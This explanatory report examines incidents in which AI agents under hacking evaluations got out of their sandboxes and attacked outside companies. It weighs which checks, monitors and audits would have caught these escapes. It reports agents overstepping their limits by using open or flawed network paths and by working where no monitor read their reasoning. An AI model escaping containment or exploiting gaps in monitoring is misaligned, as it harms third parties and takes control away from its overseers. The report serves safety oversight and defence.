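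AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI (2026), describing the same tests, adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. It is adding finer controls on which sites agents can reach and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also adding checks that each task has a solution, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that there was none.

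### Which checks might have caught the failures

The table gives a judgement of whether each type of check would have revealed the problem. These judgements are inferred from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the missing checks in place.

| Incident | Startup probe | Coverage measurement | Log check | Renewed permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | Very likely | Likely | Likely, but only after an agent had gone online | Unlikely |
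| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unlikely | Likely to reveal the missing monitors | Likely, from late May | Possibly, before evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| AISI | No | Likely to reveal that nothing watched the runs live | Yes, after three days | Likely |

A startup probe suits the Anthropic and Google cases because the connection was open. OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed the same probe, since it did block direct connections and the agents had to find flaws in another service. At AISI, the probe would have confirmed that the internet connection was open, as intended.

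A renewed permission check fits AISI's case best, because someone had knowingly accepted the risk and the reason for accepting it weakened as the models became more capable. Anthropic had never approved internet access for its evaluations, so it had no approval to review. OpenAI did make a new decision when it restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and a reviewer who knew about the forbidden internet access in May might have refused the restart.

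For OpenAI, the most useful coverage measurement would have been a list of every kind of agent activity in the company and the monitors that ran on each. Making this list takes no hacking skill, and it would have shown that no monitor read the agents' reasoning during the hacking evaluations. It would not have revealed the unknown flaws in the software service, because finding those would have required someone to attack the sandbox with at least as much skill and persistence as the agents had.

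Checking network logs looks promising in all three rows, partly because a sealed environment should have no outside traffic. Any connection to a public address would be a fault, so an investigator would not need to judge whether an attack was part of the exercise. The check can detect a connection only after it has occurred, but that could still leave time to act. Anthropic's four incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an hourly check would probably have interrupted many of them.

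Hindsight makes all these judgements too favourable. Anyone who knows that the internet connection was open will think of testing it, but a tester in January would have had many other possible faults to consider.

### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

The number of known incidents depends heavily on who looked for them and who published the results. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which missed a case the first time. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google decided not to publish its incidents because they had caused no damage, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Searches that find nothing attract less attention. In a post mainly about attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) mentions that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

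The incidents are also not independent. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Irregular was working with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that models from all four got online because of a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment. Irregular says the later disclosures involve the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three incidents. Someone counting failures could therefore get one, four or more, depending on whether they count causes, companies or break-ins.

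Rates from one set of tests do not apply to another. Agents went beyond what they were allowed to do in 8% of AISI's runs but attacked real systems in fewer than 0.01% of Irregular's advanced simulations. AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, gave its agents open internet access and used a different task. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, in which the usual filters are on and people don't normally ask agents to hack anything.

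Counting harmful incidents also underestimates how often checks are broken. An open connection that no agent uses causes no incident, even though the check has failed. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Without the review, outsiders would not have learned of them.

### What managers report about their own checks

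Surveys can cover organisations that have never published an incident. Illumio, a company that sells software for containing security breaches, surveyed 1,100 decision-makers. Of these, 84% claimed visibility into AI access, 49% said they could audit every action, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI before setting safeguards.

In the first two answers, 84% claimed visibility and 51% did not say they could audit every action, so at least 35% of the sample (84 + 51 − 100) claimed visibility without claiming a complete audit. A claim of visibility can mean very little, since a manager could base it on a log that misses many actions.

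Illumio benefits commercially if managers conclude they have deployed AI too quickly and lack control over it. The figures could still be accurate, but a sponsor can choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. The wording may also have raised the 62% figure, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys. It would be fairer to ask whether deployment or safeguards came first.

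A random sample of 1,100 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not wrong answers from managers who are mistaken about their own systems. The incidents show how easily such mistakes happen. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff would presumably have answered, wrongly, that their hacking evaluations had no internet access.

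Wei's study of open agent projects avoided this problem by reading their code, but its figures can't confirm Illumio's, because they cover published code and Illumio's cover companies' own systems. A survey could get more accurate answers by asking when someone last tried a forbidden action on purpose and what happened, because managers who have never run such a test would find it harder to give a reassuring answer.

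### Audits by outsiders

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first US state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Such an audit will reveal more if the auditor tests the safeguards instead of only confirming that they exist. In June 2026, OpenAI had a sandbox that it had tested, monitors that covered most internal coding and an incident response plan, and it could have shown all three to an auditor. The auditor would have found the weaknesses that mattered in July only by asking which monitors ran on the hacking evaluations or by tracing what happened after the alert of 27 June.

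The terms of access matter too. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they accepted free use of its models. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so they could not judge whether the repairs would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators also admit they had in mind, while writing, that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Legally required audits could reduce that pressure, provided companies cannot choose a more lenient auditor.

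METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wider access. It can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

Even with a thorough yearly audit, a fault that only the audit can detect lasts six months on average, by the earlier formula. Anthropic's open connection lasted about that long, from at least January until July. Auditors could do more by examining the company's daily tests. For example, they might open a forbidden connection in a test environment without telling the staff who run the startup check, and see whether the next evaluation starts anyway.
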